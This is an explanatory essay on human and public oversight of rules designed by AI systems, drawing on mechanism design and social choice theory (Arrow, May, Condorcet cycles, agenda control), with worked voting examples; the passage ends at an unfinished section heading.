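# Human oversight of AI-designed rules and institutions, and majority preference

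## How AI systems design rules, and where people can intervene

AI systems have begun to design rules that people live under. They draft bills and regulations, and in experiments they have devised ways to share money, set taxes and manage common resources. Human oversight of such rules means that people can guide the design of the rules, reject them, and remove them later. Here, a "rule-designing system" is an AI system that proposes, drafts or learns rules for others. The "developer" is the people or organisation that build or commission the system and set its goal.

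### A rule for sharing a return

Savings clubs and farm cooperatives need a rule for sharing the return on money their members invest together. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues studied such rules with a four-player game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round, every player receives some coins, puts any number of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the four players. In the most unequal version, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive 2 each.

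Suppose the rule is equal shares. A player who puts in one coin turns it into 1.6 coins, but three-quarters of that goes to the other players and only 0.4 comes back. Anyone who cares only about their own coins will put in nothing.

Paying each player in proportion to the coins they put in, or shares by amount, removes that problem because every coin comes back as 1.6. But it also keeps the rich player five times as rich as the others. Shares by fraction are a compromise. The payout depends on the fraction of their own coins that each player puts in, so 2 out of 2 counts as much as 10 out of 10. The three poorer players then gain by putting in everything, but the rich player would lose by doing so, because 10 coins would come back as 6.4.

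If all four players understand the rule and look only to their own gain, one round ends like this:

| Rule | Who puts coins in | Coins afterwards | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Nobody | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 0.375 |
| Shares by amount | Everybody, all they have | 16, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 25.6 | 0.375 |
| Shares by fraction | The poorer three, all they have | 10, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.6 | 0.26 |

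The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It equals the average gap between each player's holding and every player's, including their own, divided by twice the mean holding. If four players hold 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the average gap is 3 and the mean is 4, so the coefficient is 3/8, or 0.375. Koster and colleagues describe this as close to the level of inequality in Russia.

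Equal shares leave these players exactly as unequal as they started because there is nothing to share, even though this rule sounds the most egalitarian. Real people are less calculating, but among the 756 players in Koster and colleagues' first experiment, contributions also fell over ten rounds under equal shares. They rose under shares by amount. Under shares by fraction, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

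So the designer has to predict what people will do once the rule is in force and then decide which of the resulting outcomes is best, rather than just write down a division that looks fair.

### Mechanism design

Economists call the theory of this problem mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants do or report into an outcome, such as who receives what. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) described the field as the engineering side of economics. Mechanism designers start with the result they want and work back to an institution that would produce it, whereas most economists try to predict the results of existing institutions.

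Designing rules is hard because the designer usually doesn't know what the participants want, and the participants have aims of their own, so they may have no reason to reveal it. *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) gives the example of a government that wants to award a radio licence to the company that values it most. If the government asks each company how much it values the licence, every company exaggerates. If it sells to the highest bidder at the price bid, every company bids less than the licence is worth to it, in the hope of a bargain.

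The economist William Vickrey's solution is to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose the licence is worth $10 million to a company and a rival bids $8 million. The company pays $8 million whether it bids $9 million or $10 million. If it bid $7 million, it would lose a profitable licence. Bidding $12 million could leave it paying $11 million if a rival bid that much. The company therefore does best to bid what the licence is worth to it. Economists call a mechanism with this property incentive compatible.

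All of this takes the designer's goal as given. In Maskin's lecture, who the designer is depends on the setting. The seller chooses the auction format, and the framers of a constitution choose the electoral procedure. The mathematics works equally well for a seller seeking revenue and a government seeking the public good. Oversight is about a separate question, which is whether the people under a mechanism had any say in its goal.

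Mechanism design also quickly becomes too hard to do by hand. In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of machine learning in this field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues note that theorists have only partly solved the auction with two bidders and two items. Theorists also tend to assume that players calculate well, which people often don't. Both difficulties are reasons to let a computer search for rules.

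### Drafting, learning and applying

An AI system can have to do with a rule in three ways, and they call for different kinds of oversight.

An AI system can draft the text of a rule. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that US congressional staff draft bills with chatbots, and ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A person can read a draft and object to a clause. The draft's goal may be harder to identify, because it comes partly from the user's instructions and partly from whatever the model learned in training.

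An AI system can learn the rule. This requires an objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely, repeating this many times. For the joint investment, the action would be a way of dividing the fund. The score could be the total number of coins, the equality of the result, or the players' votes (as in Koster and colleagues' main experiments). The system stores the learned rule in the numerical settings of a neural network, and nobody writes it down.

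Human players are too slow and expensive for that much trial and error, so developers mostly train against simulated people. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the system infers simulated participants' hidden traits from their behaviour and adjusts their incentives to maximise their total returns. Some researchers then rewrite the learned rule in a form people can read. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reduces a trained system's decisions to formulas based on how much of the shared resource is left and how many neighbours a participant has. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described work on learned rules as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, whereas AI drafting is already part of government work.

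AI systems can also combine drafting and learning. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund, and a rule turns their ballots into a list of projects that fits the budget. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, had a language model write such rules as code, scored each one on real ballots, and gave the better ones back to the model to develop into new rules. The score rises with the voters' total satisfaction and falls when a group that agrees on certain projects, and whose share of the budget would pay for them, gets less satisfaction than those projects would have given it. On more than 600 real cases from North America and Europe, the new rules generally produced more satisfaction than expert-written rules, at a similar level of fairness. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under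 Strategic Provider Response* (2026) applies a similar search to hospital policies.

People can inspect code of this kind, which is an advantage over a neural network. But being able to inspect it doesn't settle who was in charge. The residents had voted on projects, while the researchers decided how heavily unfairness should count against a rule.

Finally, an AI system can apply a rule case by case. Michigan has a tool that helps employees check food-aid cases line by line before the money goes out, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Here the rule already exists, and the worry is errors in applying it. But applying a rule can also involve making one. A formula that sets how many hours of care someone receives is a mechanism, whatever the statute says. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net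 programs* (2026), Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined home-care benefits, blames it for a drop in thousands of people's hours.

### From objective to repeal

A cooperative of 300 households that invests together might use an AI system to design a rule for sharing the return. Its members could intervene at six points.

1. They could choose the objective. In the table above, a system that maximises total coins would pick shares by amount, and one that minimises the Gini coefficient would pick shares by fraction, so the choice of objective can decide the matter before training starts. No established science tells a developer which goal to optimise, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, observe. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose to start with a vote on it. Participants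 might choose between the sum of everyone's gains and the gains of the worst-off person; the system then designs rules to match, people live under them for a while, and the cycle begins again. Even in this scheme somebody has to write the list of objectives on the ballot.

2. They could supply preference data, meaning votes, survey answers or records of behaviour from which the system learns what people like. The developer still decides whom to sample and how to add up the answers. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their behaviour will feed into training may try to sway the result.

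3. They could choose the options. A search discards low-scoring rules as it goes, and a developer may show the members two survivors or twenty. A rule that never reaches them can't win their vote.

4. They could deliberate, which is to say argue about the candidates before voting, and perhaps ask for something that isn't on the list. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes alone gives "only a limited version of democracy", partly because it leaves this out.

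5. They could ratify the rule. Ratification is the human decision that brings a proposed rule into force, and it is worth little if the members can't tell what they are agreeing to. Developers can help by keeping the system simple: Koster and colleagues gave theirs no memory of earlier rounds, so a two-dimensional chart can display its whole policy.

6. They could monitor the rule and repeal it. People adapt to rules, and a division that worked in its first year may invite some new form of free riding by its third. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which concerns rules for populations of AI agents, makes the case that nobody can design an institution once and assume it will work as intended. The point holds at least as well for households. They would need figures on who gains and who loses, and a way to vote the rule out that doesn't depend on the developer's consent.

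### Oversight by officials and oversight by the public

At each of these points, someone other than the members could decide. The developer could pick the objective, a board could ratify the rule, and an auditor could monitor it. Humans would then oversee the system from start to finish, but the 300 households would have no part in that oversight.

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, explains why some systems need more than a human supervisor. A "human in the loop" supervises an automated system, overrides it when it goes wrong, and is accountable for any harm it causes. This works well when everyone shares the goal. Airline passengers all want to land safely, for example, so they don't need to vote on how the pilot supervises the autopilot. But when people disagree about what a system is for, a competent supervisor can't resolve the disagreement. Society then has to agree on which values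 take priority and how to distribute the benefits and burdens. Rahwan's "society in the loop" adds that agreement to human supervision. A rule for dividing money among people of unequal means clearly needs such an agreement.

Most oversight in use is supervisory. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD), for example, has a standard for automated decisions that calls for appropriate human oversight, and it reviews the standard every three years. People on benefits are better off if this oversight catches mistakes, but it doesn't give them a say in what the benefit rules are.

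The phrase "in the loop" can obscure how little the players decided. Oliver Hauser, a co-author of Koster and colleagues' study, said in a University of Exeter (2022) announcement that humans stay in the loop because the system learned by maximising their votes. Saetra et al. (2022) replied in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* that the method is essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. Hauser is right that the players' votes shaped the rule. But the players supplied data and chose between two rules for one more round of a game, and the researchers decided nearly everything else. A cooperative would be poorly run if its members had so little control, though the arrangement is reasonable for an experiment.

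Public control doesn't guarantee competent supervision either. The 300 households could vote overwhelmingly for a rule whose code miscalculates their shares, and they would need someone with the skill to notice the error.

Whether most members like a rule is also a separate question from whether they can change it. A developer with good survey data could impose a rule that most members like, but they would have no way to replace it when their circumstances changed. Members with full power of repeal could spend years under a rule that most of them dislike, because nobody had put a better one to the vote. Anyone judging an AI-designed rule therefore has to ask whether it matches what most of the people under it want, and whether they could change it if it did not.

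## What counts as a majority preference, and when none exists

Whether most people prefer a rule depends on what they compare it with. Saying that a rule reflects majority preference can mean that most people prefer it to the status quo, the rule that stays in force if they reject the proposal, or that most people prefer it to every alternative. It can also mean that most people would prefer it if they understood it and had time to think it over.

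A proposal can win against the status quo and still lose to an alternative. Suppose the four players in Koster and colleagues' investment game currently share the fund equally, and a rule-designing system proposes shares by amount. Everyone gains, so the proposal wins 4 to 0. Under shares by fraction, the three poorer players would still get 3.2 coins each, but the rich player would get 10 instead of 16. Since their own payoffs would be the same, the poorer players might well vote for the smaller gap. Shares by fraction would then beat shares by amount 3 to 1. A developer could truthfully report that the players unanimously preferred shares by amount to equal shares, and leave out the rule that would have beaten it.

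Reflection can produce a different majority. Many players would probably pick equal shares from a one-line description, then change their minds when they learned that the fund would stay empty. For something as complicated as a tax code, the informed majority is arguably the one that matters. But it is also the easiest to invent, because voters usually haven't done the reflection, and a developer who dislikes the result of a vote can always say that they would have changed their minds.

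### Two options

With exactly two options, the case for simple majority is very strong. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only voting rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

1. The rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
2. It treats voters alike. If two people swap ballots, nothing changes.
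3. It treats the options alike. If every voter changes sides, so does the result.
4. It responds to changes of mind. If the vote is tied and one person switches to an option, that option wins, and extra support never hurts an option that is already ahead.

If voters are treated equally, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the options are also treated equally, 150 votes each must be a tie. And if one voter switching sides breaks a tie, then 151 to 149 is a win, and so is any larger margin.

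Any other voting rule has to break one of these conditions, and the condition it breaks helps to show what the rule is for. Suppose the cooperative of 300 households requires a two-thirds majority for any change. A proposal with 199 votes would fail and the status quo would win with 101, so the requirement favours the status quo. There can be good reasons to favour one option, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. But the two-thirds requirement protects whichever rule is in force, so it makes a rule designed by an AI system harder to adopt and, once adopted, harder for the members to change.

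May's theorem does not cover how the two options got on the ballot. It also does not account for how strongly people feel, which matters a great deal to those who lose.

Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who founded much of this field, offered a different argument for majorities, which applies to questions of fact, such as whether households will keep investing under a new rule. Suppose 301 members each have a 55 percent chance of judging this correctly, and they judge independently. The majority will then be right about 96 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as members are added. But if they all rely on the developer's forecast, they will be right or wrong together, and 301 votes will provide almost no more information than one. A large majority that has read the same briefing is therefore weak evidence that the rule will work, even if it is good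 evidence that people want it.

### More than two options

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. When one exists, it has a good claim to be what the majority wants, because no other option would get more votes against it.

Even when a majority preference exists, an election can fail to reflect it. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) gives the example of Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022. The Republican Nick Begich would have beaten either of his main opponents head to head. But Alaska used instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice. Begich had the fewest first choices of the three, so he was eliminated, and the Democrat Mary Peltola won.

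The best-known guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists comes from the Scottish economist Duncan Black. Suppose five members of the cooperative vote on how much of the return to hold in reserve. Their favourite figures are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and each member likes a figure less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Then 20 percent beats every other figure, because the members who want 20, 30 and 50 percent all prefer it to anything lower, and those who want 5, 10 and 20 percent all prefer it to anything higher.

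Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up in one order, the same for everybody, so that each person has one favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. Black proved in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

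A majority preference can exist even if the five members disagree about the reserve, as long as they are disagreeing about a single number. Disagreements over tax rates and the cost of a public project are often like this. Disagreements over a learned rule with thousands of numerical settings usually aren't, because one version may be better for the poor, another for newcomers and a third for people who save, and these versions can't all be placed in order on a single scale.

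### Dividing a fixed sum

Three groups of equal size have to divide 10 coins, and each group cares only about its own share. There are three proposals:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Y beats X, because Groups 1 and 3 gain from the change. Z beats Y, because Groups 2 and 3 gain. X beats Z, because Groups 1 and 2 gain. Every vote is two to one, and the groups could keep voting to replace each option with another forever.

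Group 1 ranks the proposals Y, X, Z; Group 2 ranks them X, Z, Y; and Group 3 ranks them Z, Y, X. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, since a majority prefers Y to X, X to Z, and Z to Y. Condorcet discovered in 1785 that this can happen. No proposal has majority support against both of the others, so neither a better survey nor a cleverer AI system could find one that does.

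Every fixed split loses to some other split, because if the coins of any group that has some are divided between the other two, both of those groups will vote for the change. Even an equal split, which gives each group 3⅓ coins, loses to X, which gives Groups 1 and 2 five each. In a cooperative of 300 self-interested households, the majority can be much larger than two to one. If 299 of them divide the last household's share among themselves, the new split wins 299 to 1.

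This is why cycles arise most easily in votes about redistribution. When members divide a fixed sum, some majority could always gain by taking from somebody else, whereas a majority voting on the size of a reserve can't do much better than the median. Arrow, whose theorem comes next, pointed out that if people care only about their own share, a voting method needn't handle every conceivable preference, since nobody will ask for less. But the cycle remains even with this narrower range of preferences.

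Most clubs don't keep taking money from one member after another, because people care about fairness and expect to meet again. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) confirms that there is no Condorcet winner when a group divides a dollar once, but cites a 2009 result by Bernheim and Slavov that a form of Condorcet winner can exist when the same people do so repeatedly. The paper also works through a game in which one of three players has a veto. That player would take the whole dollar in a single round, but in the repeated game fairly simple schemes can sustain an equal split. Repetition can therefore stabilize a group if its members can see who is paying whom, but these schemes collapse if the player with the veto can make and receive secret payments.

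Another remedy is to vote on a narrower set of rules. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) treats cycles as normal in votes over redistribution rules, but identifies three families of rules in which a majority winner always exists. To see how this can happen, suppose households vote only on how to mix two fixed divisions, such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other. Every household that isn't indifferent wants more weight on the division that pays it more. If more than half of all households favor the same division, it gets all the weight. If neither division has that much support, no mixture has a majority against it.

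However, the result holds only within the family. The winning mixture is still a fixed split, and a majority would abandon it for some split outside the family if anyone were allowed to propose one. When a cycle exists, the outcome depends heavily on who may make proposals and in what order. In a model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), for example, the person who controls the agenda can get the entire dollar within three rounds.

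### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with head-to-head voting, and a better way of counting would find the popular choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there are limits to this hope. He considered methods that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version of his conditions, which in plain words are these:

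1. The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.
5. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

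When a finite group of at least two people chooses among three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Head-to-head majority voting fails only the condition that rules out cycles.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters that helps to explain it:

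| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

These voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, which is a cycle. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first with 6 first choices, and A then beats B. If two of the voters who rank A, C, B move C to first place, A has only 6 first choices and is eliminated first. B then beats C and wins the election, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

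The same original ballots also produce three different winners under three respectable methods. A wins under instant runoff. B wins under ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, and C wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot. A developer who called any of these "the voters' choice" would be reporting a result that depends on the method as well as the votes.

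Arrow ruled out a method that meets all five conditions at once, whatever people want. He didn't show that every voting method is a dictatorship or that groups can't decide anything sensibly. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, head-to-head voting meets the other four conditions. If a particular group of voters has a Condorcet winner, that option still beats each of the others head-to-head. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use more than rankings, such as measures of how much each person gains that can be compared between people.

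Many theorists would give up the fifth condition first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" is a misleading word for what it excludes. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have been absurd to let voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln affect the order of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but the condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues draw a similar lesson for AI systems trained on human preferences. They argue that anyone who combines rankings and wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to let the group's ranking of two options depend partly on other options.

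A more capable AI system can't avoid these problems. Arrow's theorem concerns the relation between individual rankings and the collective one, so it applies equally whether an election official or a neural network does the counting. At most, a system can choose well among imperfect methods, and somebody has to give it the criteria for that choice.

### Voting honestly

Arrow took people's rankings as given, but voters can lie. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, each proved a theorem about voting methods that accept every combination of rankings, always pick a single winner, and allow at least three different options to win, depending on the ballots. Any such method either has a dictator or can be manipulated, meaning that for at least one set of ballots, a voter could get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

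In the 23-voter example, manipulation takes two people. A wins under instant runoff. But if two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A pretend that C is their favourite, B has only 7 first choices and is eliminated first. Those seven ballots pass to C, which beats A 15 to 8, so the two voters get their second choice instead of their last.

Majority voting between two options is safe from strategic voting, because voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win. The median is also safe if preferences are single-peaked. A member who wants a 50 percent reserve gains nothing by demanding 90, since the median stays at 20. She can move it only by naming a figure below 20, which moves it further from what she wants. The second-price auction described earlier, in which companies do best to bid honestly, is not a counterexample either, because every company would rather pay less for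 a licence than more, which rules out many conceivable rankings.

The theorem also does not establish how often people will lie. They would need to know a good deal about how everyone else is voting, and for some methods even working out the best false ballot is computationally very hard. Some tactical voting also looks harmless. Nader supporters who voted for Gore in 2000 were backing a compromise they preferred to Bush.

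When a rule-designing system learns from votes, some members will misreport their preferences if they know their answers will shape a rule about money. A developer can't remove that temptation entirely by redesigning the questionnaire, unless the new version narrows the question to two options or a single number, in which case the system would learn much less.

### Rules that come in packages

A bill or a benefits code settles many issues at once, which creates a further difficulty even if each issue has only two options. Suppose five people must decide three issues, each with options X and Y. They can also vote on two packages, one with X on every issue and one with Y on every issue. Each person supports the package that matches their views on more issues.

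| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Preferred package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Person 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| Person 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Person 4 | X | X | X | X |
| Person 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 |

In Ostrogorski's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces to a work of 1902, X wins a majority on every issue, yet most voters prefer Y as a package. The paradox involves no cycle and no dishonest voting. In an example with five voters and three issues, Persons 1, 2 and 3 each side with the majority on one issue and with the minority on the other two, so they prefer Y overall. They outvote Persons 4 and 5, who side with the majority on every issue.

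An AI system that drafts rules could easily run into this. It might survey the members on each clause, write the more popular version of each into the draft, and then see the draft lose to one with the opposite version of every clause. The survey would still have been accurate. The members would have answered one question about the individual clauses and another about the whole draft, and both answers have some claim to be what the majority wants.

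How worried to be about this paradox depends on whether people weigh the issues equally and how close the votes are. If Person 1 cares about Issue 1 more than the other two together, that person will support package X, and the paradox disappears. Most people can be on the losing side of most issues only if the winning sides average less than 75 percent of the vote. In the table, they average 60 percent (9 of 15 votes).

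In a related example from the same encyclopedia entry, 13 people vote yes or no on three propositions. "No" wins each vote 7 to 6, so the group rejects all three, even though none of the 13 voted against all three. A developer can guard against both problems by putting the whole assembled package to a vote alongside at least one serious alternative.

### Is there a popular will?

William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, drew the most pessimistic conclusion from these results, arguing in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that voting can't reveal the will of the people. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* sets out his argument with a three-voter cycle like the one above. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the result depends on the voting method or the order of the votes, so calling it the people's choice means nothing. According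 to Mackie's *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2009), Riker asked only that citizens be able to reject officials they disapprove of.

Mackie disputes this in *Democracy Defended*. He opens the book by challenging the view, which he considers the main trend in American political science, that democracy is "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible". Riker had offered real episodes in which legislatures supposedly went round in cycles, and much of Mackie's reply comes from going back to the historical records. The legal scholar Don Herzog, in a review quoted on the bookseller Hugendubel's page for the book, credits him with demolishing every one of Riker's examples.

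Ballots from ranked elections mostly support Mackie. Todd and Volić looked for a Condorcet winner in four large collections:

| Ballots | Number of votes held | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only two of the US elections had a cycle at the top. One was for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, with about 10,000 voters. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15.

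Even there, "meaningless" is too strong. Each of these three beat both of the other candidates by about 2,000 votes or more, so the voters had clearly rejected two of the five, though they hadn't chosen among the remaining three. Instant runoff elected Worlobah, as three other standard methods would have, but Todd and Volić's own method would have picked Arab. In the 16 US and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, their method agreed with the other three only six times.

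So cycles are rare in elections for public office, but the online polls suggest that this may not hold for every kind of vote. The polls that did have a winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots, so they resemble votes in a club or cooperative more closely than state elections do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds similar variety. Its collection includes Formula 1 races and the Tour de France as well as ordinary votes. Across the whole collection, 86 percent of cases have an option that beats all the others, and another 8 percent have one that beats or ties every other. Among rankings of cities, the figures are 37 and 28 percent. Some of the cases without an outright winner are therefore due to ties, which are common when there are few ballots, rather than to cycles.

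Theory also suggests that the number of options matters. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance that no Condorcet winner exists at 1 in 16 for three options and a very large electorate, under a standard model that treats every possible tally of rankings as equally likely. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a 1981 theorem by Bell, which shows that if people rank many options at random, the head-to-head results almost surely contain a cycle through all of them, so every option loses to at least one other. Real people don't rank at random, and even small shared tendencies can make cycles much less likely. But voters in elections choose among five or six candidates, whom parties have already sifted and whom voters can often place from left to right.

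A system that designs rules can generate thousands of options, and these need not fall along a single dimension. If it is free to divide a fixed sum among three or more self-interested people, it can always find a new division that gives each member of some majority more than they get now. In that setting, "most people preferred our rule to the old one" is nearly worthless as evidence, because the system could have won majority support for a great many rules, including some that reverse each other.

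Near-duplicate rules may make a Condorcet winner less likely. A search often makes small changes to a rule that is already good, so it may end with a set of rules that members can barely tell apart, with nearly tied votes between them. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, with random voters, a Condorcet winner becomes far less likely when all the head-to-head votes are close to tied. A cycle among near-identical rules does little harm if the members would be equally content with any of them, but it can do more harm if two of the rules look alike to most people and treat a few of them very differently.

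To confirm that one rule beats 999 others, the members would also need to compare it with each of them, and no cooperative will hold 999 votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training language models on human feedback, where the possible answers are effectively unlimited and people have compared only a sparse sample. A developer who says that a learned rule is the most popular one possible is therefore relying on predicted votes for nearly all the comparisons. Members can check a weaker claim, such as that the rule beat four named alternatives by stated margins.

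Riker's fallback, the power to remove whoever is in charge, looks attractive here because it requires so little of a vote. Members who can repeal a rule can protect themselves from one that nearly everybody hates. But when majority preferences form a cycle, some majority would vote out any rule, however good, so a repeal may show only that somebody offered a majority a better deal, not that the rule was bad.

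Ingham (2013) thinks both sides have drawn the wrong lesson. In his view, Mackie greatly overstates the case against frequent cycles, and there is little evidence that discussion eliminates them. But he argues that the paradoxes are most troubling for models of democracy that give ordinary citizens a small role, as Riker's does. His argument fits AI-designed rules rather well, because if members can only say yes or no to what the system proposes, a cycle leaves the real decision to the developer.

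If members had a larger role, they could reduce the danger before any search begins. They might decide that the rule must pay every household by the same formula, and leave only one number in the formula open, such as how far it favours poorer households. If preferences over that number are single-peaked, the system only has to find the median, and Mackie's confidence is justified. But members then can't vote on anything else about the rule, and whoever chooses which number to leave open has already made much of the decision.

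## Who chooses the options people vote on

A majority can only choose among the options on the ballot. Political scientists call the set of options and the order of the votes the agenda, and whoever controls it can often change the result substantially without tampering with any ballots.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied how much a proposer can gain from a single vote. Their model fits a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters. Only the superintendent can propose a budget, and if voters reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law.

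Suppose the investment cooperative votes on what percentage of its yearly return to hold in reserve. Each member prefers figures closer to their own favourite, and the median member's favourite is 40 percent. The reserve is now 10 percent. Only the manager can make proposals, and she wants 80 percent.

The median member wants 40 and the reserve is 10, so that member will vote for any proposal between 10 and 70. The manager proposes 69. Everyone who wants more than 40 also prefers 69 to 10, so the proposal wins a majority. A proposal of 40 would have beaten both 69 and 10, but only the manager could make proposals.

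How far the manager can go depends on what happens if she loses:

| Status quo | Best result for the manager |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 80 |
| 10 | Just under 70 |
| 25 | Just under 55 |
| 40 | 40, because no higher figure can win |

The worse the status quo is for the members, the stronger the manager's position. If the status quo is 0, she gets almost everything she wants, even though the members' preferences haven't changed. She can also benefit by not calling a vote. If the reserve were already 60, any figure between 20 and 60 would beat it, but she would never put one to a vote.

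Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without a vote. If they can't, a "no" vote means no tax and no service, so voters will pass an inflated budget to keep the schools open. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted proposals to make US federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every few years. An expiry date on a learned rule could cause the same problem. If the cooperative's fund pays nobody once the rule lapses, the members will accept almost any replacement. Reverting to an older, tolerable rule would be safer.

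Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain amount without a vote. This fallback depended on their tax base in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year. If districts spend what the median voter wants, their 1916 tax base shouldn't affect current spending. But if superintendents exploit the fallback, districts with a small base in 1916 should now spend more than similar districts with a large one.

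The proposer may need to know about more than the median voter. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the fallback is the old bridge, which isn't a point on the scale of new spending. The quality of the old bridge determines which of the three voters decides how much the department can get.

### Several votes in a row

A proposer who can call several votes has more room. Take the three equal, self-interested groups from the earlier example again, starting with 5, 5 and 0 coins:

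| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0 | |
| First vote | 6 | 0 | 4 | Groups 1 and 3 |
| Second vote | 0 | 1 | 9 | Groups 2 and 3 |

Each proposal won a majority, yet Groups 1 and 2 end with 0 and 1 coins instead of 5 each. The three groups would have rejected the final division two to one in a direct vote. The proposer could then call a third vote on giving Groups 1 and 2 one more coin each, Group 3 nothing, and herself the remaining 7. Groups 1 and 2 would vote for it, and no group would then have more than it started with.

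These votes exploit a majority cycle. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such cycles can stretch over nearly everything a group could choose. His theorem has three conditions:

1. The options differ in at least two respects, such as the size of the reserve and the share that goes to newcomers, so each one is a point on a map with two or more dimensions.
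2. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whatever is closer to it.
3. Every point loses to some other point.

A chain of majority votes then leads from any point to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. Agendas can even lead to outcomes worse for everybody than some available alternative.

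The third condition is much weaker than it looks. There is always a median when options vary along one dimension, but when they vary along two, each direction has its own median line, with at most half of the voters' favourite points on either side. A point is unbeaten only if all these lines pass through it. With an odd number of voters, moving one voter's favourite point slightly is usually enough to stop the lines from all meeting at one point.

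### Is the theorem realistic?

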